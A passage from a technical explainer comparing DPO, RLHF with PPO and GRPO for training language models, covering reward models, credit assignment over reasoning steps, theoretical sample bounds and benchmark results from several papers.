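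Swamy and colleagues favor the explanation that judging an answer is often easier than writing one. In a maze, a short rule is enough to judge a route: it must reach the exit without crossing a wall. But a policy has to choose the right direction at every junction. A few comparisons of routes may be enough to learn the rule, while learning all the directions from comparisons takes far more. A reward model can learn the rule from the preference pairs, and the policy can then learn the directions by trying routes that the reward model scores. With DPO, the policy has to learn the directions from the pairs alone.

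On this view, a reward model narrows the search for a policy. DPO searches over every policy the network can express, including many that aren't optimal for any simple reward. RLHF first fits a simple reward to the data, then searches for a policy that is optimal for that reward. This narrows the search only if the network learns simple rules from fewer examples than complicated ones, even though it can express both. Neural networks often do, but nobody has proved this for language models in general. The idea can be made exact in the two-token task of Shi and colleagues, where only a few features affected the reward.

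Two measurements support the explanation. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better, so judging a summary doesn't seem to take a large network. The researchers also made the reward model express its score as a sum of log probabilities, one per token, as DPO does. With the same network and data, its accuracy on new pairs dropped, and it dropped further when they added DPO's reference model. The less accurate versions were also worse at picking good summaries from a large sample.

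That last result is compatible with that of Tang and colleagues, who found no link between ranking and writing. They measured whether a policy that ranks answers well also writes good ones, while Swamy and colleagues measured whether a model that ranks well can choose among answers that another model wrote. A policy might rank old pairs accurately without writing good answers, and an accurate reward model can still identify a good answer when the policy happens to write one.

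The shuffled data are harder to reconcile with the new explanation. Those pairs carried the preference model's labels, so the offline policy could also learn any simple rule that the model had learned. If only the rule mattered, the order of the pairs should have made little difference. Online training probably has two separate advantages. The reward model extracts more from the human judgments, and sampling from the current policy applies what it has learned to answers the policy currently produces. How much each contributes probably depends on the task, and neither group tested anything far beyond summaries and chat with small models.

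In 2023, researchers asked whether a classification loss could replace PPO, but these results have changed the question. Swamy and colleagues used DPO's loss throughout their runs, and a reward model and new samples still improved performance, so the loss itself is not the main obstacle. Later experiments by Shi and colleagues therefore compare RLHF with online DPO.

### What DPO saves

The main practical reason to use DPO is that it needs less compute. Ivison and colleagues trained their 13-billion-parameter models on 128 or 256 of Google's TPU chips. On about 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs, DPO took 9 hours, while PPO took 3 days on 256 chips, plus roughly 10 hours to train its reward model. They don't say how many chips the DPO run used. PPO used at least 8 times as many chip-hours if DPO also ran on 256 chips, and at least 16 times as many if it ran on 128.

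Generating text, the step that DPO skips, accounted for more than 95% of PPO's training time. DPO also avoids a lot of engineering. To get stable PPO runs, Ivison and colleagues initialized the value model from the reward model and gave a large negative reward to any answer that hit the length limit. They trained for only one pass over the prompts because further passes brought no benefit and sometimes made the run collapse. For DPO, they tried three values of $\beta$ and three learning rates, and settled on values that earlier projects had used.

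Generating more answers at once can make PPO faster, but the model then trains on slightly outdated answers. Ivison and colleagues generated 512 answers at a time instead of 64, which cut a 60-hour run to 12 hours. This destabilized training at first because the value model's estimates were out of date, so they had to recompute the estimates for each small batch. The faster run then averaged 61.1, compared with 61.7 for the slower run and 61.0 for DPO on the same data.

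## What a verdict on a whole answer says about its steps

Most of the comparisons so far involved summaries and chat, where a verdict on the whole text is usually a fair verdict on its parts. But a long solution can be sound for thirty steps and go wrong on the next. Credit assignment means working out which parts of an answer led to the verdict on the whole. DPO and the standard reinforcement learning used to train reasoning models both do this very crudely.

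### One weight for every token

The log probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so the DPO gradient is one too. Oi, Ukai and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization*, write the DPO loss with this sum inside a single sigmoid. Differentiating it gives the direction in which training moves the policy:

$$c\,\Big[\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t}) - \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})\Big], \qquad c = \beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big).$$

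The number $c$ depends on the pair as a whole and applies equally to every token in both answers. If a rejected chain has 40 steps and its first mistake is at step 31, training pushes down the probability of the 30 sound steps with the same weight as that of the mistake. If a chosen chain reaches the right answer through two errors that cancel, training pushes up the probability of both errors.

The same weight can affect tokens differently. An update to a token with probability $p$ moves that token's own score in proportion to $1-p$, so a token at 0.99 moves only a seventieth as much as one at 0.3. Routine text therefore changes little, and most of the change falls on tokens where the policy was uncertain. These aren't necessarily the tokens where the reasoning went wrong, because a policy can be confident about a wrong step and uncertain about a correct one.

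If both answers begin with the same 30 steps, word for word, the gradient terms for those steps cancel exactly, so the pair affects only what comes after. Training on step pairs relies on this cancellation, but two independently written solutions rarely share more than a few opening words.

With enough answers, the verdicts start to separate good steps from bad ones. In the pencil problem, the third step divides 126 by 7 and the final answer should be 23. If the policy gets the division right in 60% of its chains, and reaches 23 in 90% of those chains and by luck in 5% of the others, its overall success rate is 56%.

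| Division in step three | Share of all chains | Share of chains that reach 23 | Share of chains that don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 60% | 96% | 14% |
| Wrong | 40% | 4% | 86% |

If each pair contains one successful chain and one failed one, the right division appears mostly in chosen answers and the wrong one mostly in rejected answers. Every chain gets the multiplication in step one right, so training raises its probability as often as it lowers it. But separating good steps from bad ones this way takes many answers to the same problem, and a DPO dataset usually has two. The rest of the averaging must happen across different problems, which works only to the extent that the network generalizes between similar steps.

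### Step rewards that no comparison can separate

Even unlimited comparisons of whole answers cannot determine the rewards of single steps. Suppose the three steps of a chain have rewards (0, 0, 1). The rewards (1, −1, 1) have the same total, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only totals. If every other chain that passes through the point between the first two steps also gets +1 on arriving there and −1 on leaving, no comparison of whole answers can distinguish the two reward schemes.

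More generally, assign a number $\Phi(s)$ to every partial solution $s$, with zero for the bare prompt and for any finished answer. Then change the reward for a step from $s$ to $s'$ as follows:

$$r'(s \to s') = r(s \to s') + \Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Along a complete chain, each $\Phi$ appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the total stays the same. In the example, $\Phi$ is 1 after the first step and 0 everywhere else. Changing the rewards in this way is called potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell analyzed in 1999 as a way to give a learner more frequent rewards without changing which policy is best.

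The ambiguity therefore doesn't change the optimal policy, because the formula for that policy uses only the reward of the whole answer. The probabilities of whole answers determine the probabilities of their steps. In the pencil problem, with a reward of 1 for reaching 23 and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy gets the division right in 96% of chains, up from 60%, although nobody has scored a division. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) makes a similar point about random rewards. Comparisons of expected reward don't show how the reward varies around its mean, but most applications don't require that information.

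"Best" here means best at earning the verdict. The other 4% of the optimal policy's chains contain a wrong division and a second error that cancels it, and they remain because they reach 23. If a developer wants sound reasoning as well as right answers, a check of the final answer is the wrong reward, and more data won't fix it. A judge who reads the whole solution could reject such a chain, but the verdict still wouldn't show which step was wrong.

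### How many answers it takes

So whole-answer verdicts are enough in principle, and the obstacle is the amount and coverage of the data. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, give the main theoretical argument that the obstacle is modest. Their learner sees $N$ complete chains of $H$ steps, each with only its total reward, and fits a model of step rewards whose sums match the totals. With high probability, the model's estimate of any policy's expected reward is then off by at most an amount on the order of

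$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \log |\mathcal{R}|}{N}},$$

where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of reward functions under consideration. The coefficient $C$ measures coverage step by step. For each state and each step available there, it compares how often the new policy takes that step with how often the policy that wrote the data did, and it is the largest of these ratios. If $C$ stays fixed, chains ten times as long need a thousand times as many examples for the same guarantee. That is a lot, but the growth is polynomial rather than exponential. Jia and colleagues conclude that any measured advantage of step labels probably comes from weaknesses in the algorithms that use outcome labels.

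The theorem assumes that a fixed policy generated the data, that the true step rewards are among the candidates, and that the data cover the steps the new policy takes. The result is still surprising, because errors in a fitted reward can cancel. The reward could be 1 too high for the first half of a chain and 1 too low for the second half, and the total would still be right. The proof handles this by comparing all the chains that pass through the same state. If many beginnings lead to a state and many endings follow it, the errors have to cancel in every combination. That can happen only if the error up to that state is nearly the same by every route, which makes it a harmless shaping term.

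This argument applies poorly to language models. Their state is the entire text so far, so only one route leads to each state, and there are no combinations to compare. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that $C$ then essentially becomes the ratio for whole answers. Suppose each of 40 steps offers two options, the policy that wrote the data picked at random, and the new policy always picks the first. $C$ is 2 if the state records none of these choices, but $2^{40}$, or about a trillion, if the text records all of them.

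A similar bound holds for DPO, with an extra factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards. This bound too improves on earlier ones mainly in settings like robotics, where different histories can lead to the same position. A language model may well treat two phrasings of the same partial result as nearly the same state. Its coverage would then be better than this worst case, though the theorem doesn't quantify the difference.

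*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that gathers its own chains. With good coverage, a learner that sees only the total reward for each chain of $H$ steps needs at most about $H$ times as many chains as a leading method that sees step rewards. Whole-answer preferences work about as well as total rewards. But even short chains can be much harder to learn from without step rewards. The paper constructs two-step problems in which the reward depends on $d$ features. Step rewards allow a learner to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy in about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ attempts, while outcome rewards require a number exponential in $d$.

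For long chains, Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, makes the strongest theoretical case for step labels. He treats a chain of reasoning like a production line whose product gets one inspection at the end, and asks how many inspections it takes to tell a good stage from a bad one. If step $t$ is either sound or faulty, the number of outcomes needed is at least

$$n \ge \frac{(1-\epsilon)^2}{\eta^{H-t}\,\Delta^2}.$$

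Here $\epsilon$ is the permitted error rate (the sum of the chances of the two kinds of mistake), and $\Delta^2$ measures how much the two cases differ immediately after step $t$. The factor $\eta$ is the share of this difference that remains after each later step. In one of Emadi's examples, every step has a probability $p$ of turning a good state bad or a bad one good, which gives $\eta = (1-2p)^2$. With $p = 0.1$, $\Delta^2 = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, detecting a fault takes at least 45 outcomes if it occurs at step 31 of 40, and at least 29 million if it occurs at step 1.

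Sampling more chains from the same starting point has limited benefit because their outcomes are correlated. With a correlation of 0.1, any number of chains provides no more information than ten independent ones. Emadi's results don't contradict those of Jia and colleagues, because he describes cases where the coverage coefficient grows exponentially with length.

How much this matters for real reasoning depends on $\eta$. In the example, later steps repair a fault as often as they cause one. Suppose instead that no fault is ever repaired and that the policy gets each later step right 99% of the time. A chain that is sound after step 1 then succeeds 68% of the time and a faulty one never does, so a few outcomes are enough to see the difference. The signal fades quickly only when later steps often introduce or repair faults. The early step then has little effect on the result anyway, at least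 until the policy improves.

Step labels also cost more. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives the example of a compliance assistant whose legal reasoning has 12 steps, each needing its own verdict. Emadi points out that adding the labels together can also produce the wrong objective. A policy that gets 99% of its steps right averages 99 out of 100 on a 100-step problem, but only 37% of its chains contain no mistake.

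A cheaper way to score steps is to sample completions, or rollouts, from each partial solution and count how many succeed. In the pencil problem, the success rate is 56% before the division, 90% after a right division and 5% after a wrong one. Jia and colleagues prove that the change in success rate, called the advantage of a step, is a safe reward. The right division gets +0.34 and the wrong one gets −0.51, even if the chain later reaches the right answer by luck. The advantages along any chain add up to the final result minus the initial success rate, so this is again a form of shaping, and the best policy is the same whichever policy generates the rollouts. A chain that succeeds by luck therefore still gets the same total as a sound one.

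Using the success rate as the reward, which Jia and colleagues say is common practice, can favor the wrong policy. Suppose approach A always ends in an answer worth 0.8. Approach B leads to a perfect answer, worth 1, if the next step is right, but the policy that generates the rollouts takes that step only a tenth of the time. Adding the expected values after each of the two steps gives 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 for A and 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 for B with the right next step. B scores lower despite its better answer because the sum counts A's 0.8 twice.

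### Why reinforcement learning copes with one score per answer

GRPO with an outcome reward trained DeepSeek-R1 to reason at length, even though that reward, like DPO's feedback, applies only to whole answers. So the lack of feedback on individual steps can't by itself explain why DPO would fail to teach long reasoning, although this is a popular argument.

GRPO samples many fresh answers to the same prompt. With the group's success rate of 0.56 as the baseline, each successful chain gets +0.44 and each failed one gets −0.56. Chains with a wrong division fail 95% of the time, so they average −0.51, while chains with the right division average +0.34. These averages equal the step advantages that rollouts would give, except that GRPO also divides by the standard deviation. One score per answer therefore assigns the right credit on average. It can be badly wrong about any single chain, but a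 larger sample reduces the noise.

DPO's first update has the same property if the pairs are fresh. Let $P$ be the policy's success rate on a prompt, and let every pair consist of a right and a wrong answer that the policy has just written. The average of $\nabla \log \pi(y)$ is $\nabla P / P$ over right answers and $-\nabla P/(1-P)$ over wrong ones. DPO follows the difference between the two, and GRPO's normalized update has a similar form:

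$$\text{DPO:}\;\; \frac{\nabla P}{P(1-P)} \qquad\qquad \text{GRPO:}\;\; \frac{\nabla P}{\sqrt{P(1-P)}}$$

At first, apart from constant factors, GRPO and DPO both move the policy toward a higher success rate and differ only in how strongly they respond to each prompt. GRPO then samples again, so it keeps measuring which steps lead the current policy to success. DPO with fixed pairs keeps training on old chains, whose statistics describe an earlier policy. With a single pair per prompt, its estimate was also very noisy from the start. This fits the shuffling experiment of Tang and colleagues, in which pairs from an online run lost most of their value on most tasks when they were presented out of order.

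Outcome rewards can also make a model write about individual steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyzes a model that writes out its thoughts before predicting an outcome. If the predictions are accurate and the outcome depends closely on which steps were correct, the thoughts have to contain information about the steps. This argument fails if the model can guess the outcome from a shortcut in its input, or if the outcome depends only loosely on the steps.

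The noise in GRPO's credit comes partly from its baseline. In *GRPO-λ*, Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues (2025) point out that the group average estimates the chance of success at the prompt, not at later tokens. In a chain with the wrong division, the correct addition 16 + 5 = 21 gets a penalty of −0.56. The chance of success had already fallen to 5% by then, so a fair penalty would have been about −0.05. VinePPO, a variant of PPO, gets better baselines by sampling new completions from intermediate points, but this takes much more computation.

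GRPO-λ tries to improve credit assignment without the extra samples. It adapts eligibility traces, which PPO uses to pass credit back from later tokens to earlier ones. A parameter $\lambda$ sets how quickly the credit fades with distance, and $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary GRPO. Since there is no value model, every token still starts with the answer's single advantage $A$. By their formula, token $t$ of an answer with $T$ tokens initially gets the weight

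$$A\,\big(1 + \lambda + \lambda^2 + \dots + \lambda^{T-t}\big).$$

With $\lambda = 0.99$ and 1,000 tokens, this is about $100A$ for the first token and $A$ for the last. The weight depends on position, not on whether a step is correct. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, across several training datasets.

| Starting model | GRPO (%) | GRPO-λ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion parameters | 33.4 | 34.6 |
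| Qwen trained on R1's outputs, 1.5 billion | 33.5 | 36.3 |
| Llama trained on R1's outputs, 3 billion | 14.2 | 20.0 |
| Qwen trained on R1's outputs, 7 billion | 42.9 | 45.1 |

The gains are consistent, though the largest model gained only 2.2 points, about half of the 4.5 in the abstract. They probably don't come from better placement of credit, because Parthasarathi and colleagues also tried a version that gives late tokens the larger weights, and it performed about as well during training. They also limited negative advantages to −0.1 to keep training stable. That protects the sound steps in failed chains from most of the penalty, which may account for part of the improvement. Training was still less stable than with GRPO, and they tested the method only on mathematics.

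### Changing the weights without new labels

Several variants of DPO also give tokens different weights while using the same whole-answer pairs. Token-level DPO (TDPO) adds a constraint at each token position to keep the policy near the reference model, but this doesn't identify the token that caused the failure. Temporal-decay DPO, which Shao and colleagues proposed in 2025, gives earlier tokens more weight. That would worsen the problem in the 40-step chain, because the 30 sound steps before the mistake would get more weight than the mistake itself.

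Autoregressive DPO (ADPO), the method that Oi and colleagues propose, cuts both answers into segments and compares them one by one. Let $m_i$ be the implicit reward of the chosen answer's segment $i$ minus that of the rejected answer's segment $i$. The two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\sum_i m_i\Big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{ADPO}} = -\sum_i \log \sigma(m_i).$$

Suppose there are two segments, with margins of 3 and −1. DPO adds them to get 2, so both segments get a weight of 0.12. ADPO gives the first a weight of 0.05 and the second 0.73, which concentrates training on the segment where the policy still favors the rejected answer. But that segment isn't necessarily where the rejected answer went wrong. ADPO trains the policy to make every segment of the rejected answer less likely, and it compares segments by position even if the two answers are doing different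 things there.

Oi and colleagues trained four models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and cut each answer into 256 segments. They also tested the models on 500 harder competition problems from the MATH dataset.

| Model | GSM8K, DPO (%) | GSM8K, ADPO (%) | MATH, DPO (%) | MATH, ADPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 64.4 | 68.1 | 18.0 | 21.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.0 | 78.3 | 39.8 | 41.2 |
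| Qwen3 8B | 87.0 | 88.1 | 53.8 | 55.4 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 67.8 | 70.0 | 32.0 | 33.4 |

ADPO scores higher in every comparison, although its 1.4-point lead on MATH is only seven problems. It probably does better because its gradient takes longer to vanish. At the start all the margins are zero, so every token has the same weight under both losses. Once each of 256 segments has a margin of 0.1, DPO's total margin is 25.6 and its gradient is nearly zero, while ADPO's weights have fallen only from 0.5 to 0.475. ADPO also raised the probability of the chosen answers during training, so it seems to reduce likelihood displacement. It improved chat too, with a length-corrected win rate of 45.8% on AlpacaEval 2 against DPO's 40.3%, which suggests that it improves training in general rather than giving better credit to reasoning steps.

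Another variant, cDPO, estimates which tokens in a wrong solution were critical to the failure and penalizes those more heavily. In the same experiments, cDPO beat DPO on GSM8K with all four models, by 0.2 to 5.1 points. On MATH, it did better with two models and worse with the other two. The comparison isn't quite even, because Oi and colleagues used twice the learning rate for cDPO. The method also requires answers labeled right or wrong, so it can't use ordinary chat preferences, where the rejected answer may just be less good.

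## What whole-answer pairs achieve on reasoning tasks

Early results for DPO on reasoning were poor. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, a programming model performed worse after DPO than after plain fine-tuning. Methods that repeated DPO over several rounds improved chat but produced small gains or even losses on reasoning tests. Later work got much better results from pairs of complete solutions, mainly by changing where the pairs came from and how often the model wrote new ones.

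### Pairing right solutions with wrong ones

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, built a loop that needs only problems with known final answers. They started from the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. On GSM8K, one round goes like this:

1. The current model writes 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one and sorts the solutions into right and wrong. Nobody checks the steps.
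3. The program matches right solutions with wrong ones, ten pairs per problem, which gives 55,000 to 60,000 pairs after filtering.
4. The model trains on these pairs, with a frozen copy of itself from the start of the round as the reference model. The trained model then writes the solutions for the next round.

Pang and colleagues excluded problems that had no wrong solution. They also added the human-written solution from the dataset so that every problem had at least one right solution.

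The loss for a pair is DPO's plus a fine-tuning term on the chosen solution, divided by its length:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \frac{\alpha}{|y_w|} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x), \qquad \alpha = 1,\; \beta = 0.1 \text{ on GSM8K}.$$

The usual remedy for likelihood displacement is to add an imitation term that raises the log probability of the chosen solution. For a solution of 200 tokens, this term has a weight of 0.005 on each token's log probability, a tenth of the 0.05 that DPO applies at the start. DPO's weight shrinks as the margin grows, while the imitation term's weight stays fixed. The two are equal at a margin of about 2.9, and beyond that the imitation term raises the chosen solution's probability more than DPO does.

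The same loop ran on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and on MATH, a set of competition math problems. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| After round 1 | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |
| After round 2 | 78.0 | 86.2 | 19.9 |
| After round 3 | 81.1 | 86.7 | 20.8 |
| After round 4 | 81.6 | not run | not run |
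| Starting model, majority vote over 32 answers | 70.7 | 82.9 | 18.8 |

A model can often improve by giving its own most common answer every time, and the majority vote in the last row shows roughly how much this helps. After training, the model's single answers score higher than the starting model's majority vote on all three tests, so the loop seems to have done more than make the model consistent. The lead is 11 points on GSM8K but only 2 on MATH.

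Gains shrink quickly from round to round, partly because the problems stay the same and the model makes fewer mistakes to learn from. On ARC, the number of pairs fell from about 20,000 to 11,000 to 5,000. Pang and colleagues sampled at a higher temperature in the later rounds to try to get more wrong solutions.

A second round of training on new solutions helped more than adding pairs to the first round. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round raised GSM8K accuracy from 73.1% to 74.8%, while adding a second round instead raised it to 78.0%. This fits Tang and colleagues' finding that a pair is most useful while the policy still writes answers like the ones in it.

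The added term made a large difference. Here are the results of training on the first round's solutions in different ways.

| Training | GSM8K (%) | ARC-Challenge (%) | MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| Fine-tuning on the right solutions only | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| Fine-tuning on the right solutions, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO with the added term | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |

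On GSM8K, plain DPO lowered the probability of the chosen (correct) solutions, as in other cases of displacement. Fine-tuning alone raised the probability of wrong solutions almost as much as that of correct ones. Combining the two losses raised the probability of correct solutions and lowered that of wrong ones. Fine-tuning first and then running DPO did not have this effect, presumably because nothing in the DPO stage keeps the probability of correct solutions from falling.

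Some of the chosen solutions must contain bad reasoning, because a guess on a four-option ARC question is right a quarter of the time, and the program marks a solution that reaches the right answer by luck as right. Accuracy still rose by 9 points. But Pang and colleagues measured only final answers, so their results don't show whether the reasoning became sounder or just led to the right answer more often. *LegalDrill* (2026), a paper on legal reasoning in small models, cites four other papers that report gains on reasoning from similar loops.

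### How often the model needs to write new pairs

Each round in this loop could last thousands of updates, so the model trained on pairs from an increasingly outdated version of itself. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how often the model generating the answers received the latest weights, and compared the results with GRPO. All runs started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

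The mathematics experiments used about 260,000 problems with checkable answers from the NuminaMath collection. For each problem, DPO trained on one right and one wrong solution, picked at random from those the model had written, while GRPO trained on all eight solutions in a group. The chat experiments used prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. A reward model scored the answers, and DPO trained on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers as a pair.

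The first three columns of results are accuracy on mathematics tests. The last two are scores on chat benchmarks with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| DPO, new weights every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | – | – |
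| DPO, every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| DPO, every 5 updates | – | – | – | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO achieved about half of online DPO's improvement on both Math500 and AlpacaEval 2. In mathematics, refreshing the weights every 100 updates was enough to recover the rest, but on chat prompts that interval made training unstable. The differences between the semi-online, online and GRPO runs in mathematics are mostly within the margin of error, which is about 5 points on AMC23. In chat, online DPO scored higher than GRPO on one benchmark and lower on the other.

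So the choice between DPO's loss and GRPO's matters little here once the policy trains on recent answers. Two further experiments support this, since neither pairing every right solution with every wrong one nor adding GRPO's loss to DPO's made a substantial difference.

In this comparison, however, Lanchantin and colleagues ran GRPO only on fresh samples, so the evidence that old samples cause the damage comes from DPO alone. They saw no theoretical justification for running GRPO on old samples, but Yao argues in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* that methods like GRPO can work with samples from other policies if the updates are suitably regularized.

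Adding the fine-tuning term brought no benefit in these runs, although it had added 11 points in Pang and colleagues' experiments. Lanchantin and colleagues' explanation is that the log probability of their chosen solutions hardly fell even without the term. Frequent resampling may prevent most of the displacement the term is meant to correct, but this isn't certain because the two projects also used very different models.

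When the reference model stayed fixed, online DPO on mathematics was prone to collapse into very short answers, and accuracy dropped. Early in training, the model's shorter solutions had been correct more often than its longer ones. The collapse illustrates the credit problem, because comparing whole answers rewards everything that correct answers tend to share, which here included brevity. Updating the reference model along with the generator reduced the risk of collapse, and answers then slowly got longer.

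A second side effect, seen with both losses, was that the next-token distributions became much less varied in every mathematics run that resampled. This could eventually cut off the training signal, because a model that always writes the same solution produces no mixed pairs. The researchers tried to counter this by rewarding variety directly, but found it hard to keep the level of variety stable.

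They also capped mathematics answers at 2,048 tokens. Reasoning models write far more than that, and when answers are longer, a single comparison can penalize more sound steps in the rejected answer and reward more faulty ones in the preferred answer. DPO and GRPO could therefore perform equally well at 2,000 tokens but differ at 30,000.

### How close GRPO is to DPO

The tie is less surprising in light of Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, who argue that GRPO is a form of DPO in disguise. Suppose a share $p$ of the answers in a group are right. GRPO gives each right answer an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each wrong one $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. Averaging over the group, and leaving out clipping and any correction for length, gives the update

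$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}\;\Big[\,\underset{\text{right}}{\text{mean}}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;-\; \underset{\text{wrong}}{\text{mean}}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big].$$

*When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives a similar form and points out that it amounts to comparing every right answer in the group with every wrong one. With two samples, one right and one wrong, $p$ is ½ and the update is half the difference between the two gradients. DPO moves the policy in the same direction on that pair.

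If the comparison between answers is what matters, two samples per prompt should be nearly enough. Wu and colleagues report that GRPO with two samples per prompt keeps 98.1% of its sixteen-sample performance, while generating 12.5% as many answers and taking 21% of the training time. They called the two settings "on par" in the first version of the paper.

That percentage may understate what the small group loses. If it is a ratio of final scores, a model that goes from 47% to 58% with sixteen samples would reach 56.9% with two, losing a tenth of its improvement. Lanchantin and colleagues saw a larger loss on Math500. Cutting GRPO's group from eight to four lowered accuracy from 58.1% to 55.7%, which erased more than a fifth of the gain. Raising it to twelve didn't help.

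Small groups of samples also work poorly on hard problems, because a group contributes nothing unless it includes both right and wrong answers. If the model solves a problem one time in twenty, two samples include both 9.5% of the time, while sixteen samples do so 56% of the time. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) illustrates the same waste with groups of eight, where a hard question yields no right answer and an easy one gets more samples than it needs.

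Group size also changes which problems count most. Let $P$ be the chance of solving a problem. Two samples form a mixed pair, with one correct answer and one incorrect, with probability $2P(1-P)$. For such a pair, half the difference between the gradients of the correct and incorrect answers' log-probabilities averages $\nabla P/(2P(1-P))$, so the average update with two samples is $\nabla P$. With a large group it is $\nabla P/\sqrt{P(1-P)}$. For the same $\nabla P$, a large group gives a problem with a 5% success rate 2.3 times the weight of one with a 50% success rate, while a group of two weights them equally. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) associates the plain success-rate objective with Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The average update of two-sample GRPO therefore matches that of Dr. GRPO up to a constant factor.

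GRPO and DPO differ even with two samples. DPO's weight on a pair depends on the reference model and shrinks as the policy learns to rank the pair correctly, while GRPO's weight has neither property. Rafailov and colleagues found that a model could degenerate without the shrinking weight, but they trained on fixed pairs. GRPO probably doesn't need the shrinking weight because it soon discards each pair and samples a new one.

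*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) adds that GRPO separates right answers from wrong ones using clipped probability ratios averaged over each answer's tokens. The model generates answers according to their likelihoods rather than these ratios, so an update doesn't necessarily improve how the answers rank by likelihood.

*When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) gives a counterexample for groups of more than two answers with graded rewards. Four answers have rewards of 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2. If the group contains only the best two, their advantages are +1 and −1, a gap of 2. If it contains all four, the gap between the best two is about 0.9. In DPO, the margin for a pair depends only on the prompt and the two answers. The counterexample doesn't apply to groups of two, but they have a cruder flaw, because any two unequal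 rewards produce advantages of +1 and −1, however far apart the rewards are.

The link between DPO and GRPO helps explain why online DPO performs about as well as GRPO, but it gives no reason to expect the same of DPO trained on pairs collected earlier.

### DPO on long reasoning traces

In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the Allen Institute for AI's model after every stage of its training, so its checkpoints show what offline DPO can add to a model that already reasons at length. They first fine-tuned the reasoning version on about 2.3 million examples, many with long traces from stronger reasoning models such as QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. They then applied DPO, followed by RLVR with a modified GRPO. The tests allowed answers of up to 32,768 tokens.

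These are the scores of the 32-billion-parameter model. The last column is Olmo 3.1, for which the researchers continued the reinforcement learning run.

| Test | Fine-tuning | + DPO | + RLVR, 750 steps | + RLVR, 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 95.6 | 95.9 | 96.1 | 96.2 |
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 73.5 | 76.0 | 76.8 | 80.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| OMEGA (mathematics) | 43.1 | 45.2 | 50.6 | 53.4 |
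| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFBench (exact instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

DPO raised the AIME 2025 score by 4.5 points and the programming score by 6.1, more than the first 750 steps of reinforcement learning added to either. These differences are well above the noise that Ettinger and colleagues measured on AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench, where repeated runs varied by about half a point or less. The 7-billion-parameter model shows the same pattern in programming, scoring 67.8% after fine-tuning, 75.1% after DPO and 75.2% after RLVR. This contrasts sharply with the code results of Xu and colleagues.

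Reinforcement learning after DPO raised the AIME 2025 score by another 7.4 points, and performance was still rising when the researchers ran out of compute and stopped at 2,300 steps. Instruction following depended almost entirely on RLVR and fell slightly after DPO. In chat, DPO raised the AlpacaEval score by 9.5 points, but reinforcement learning gradually erased the whole gain.

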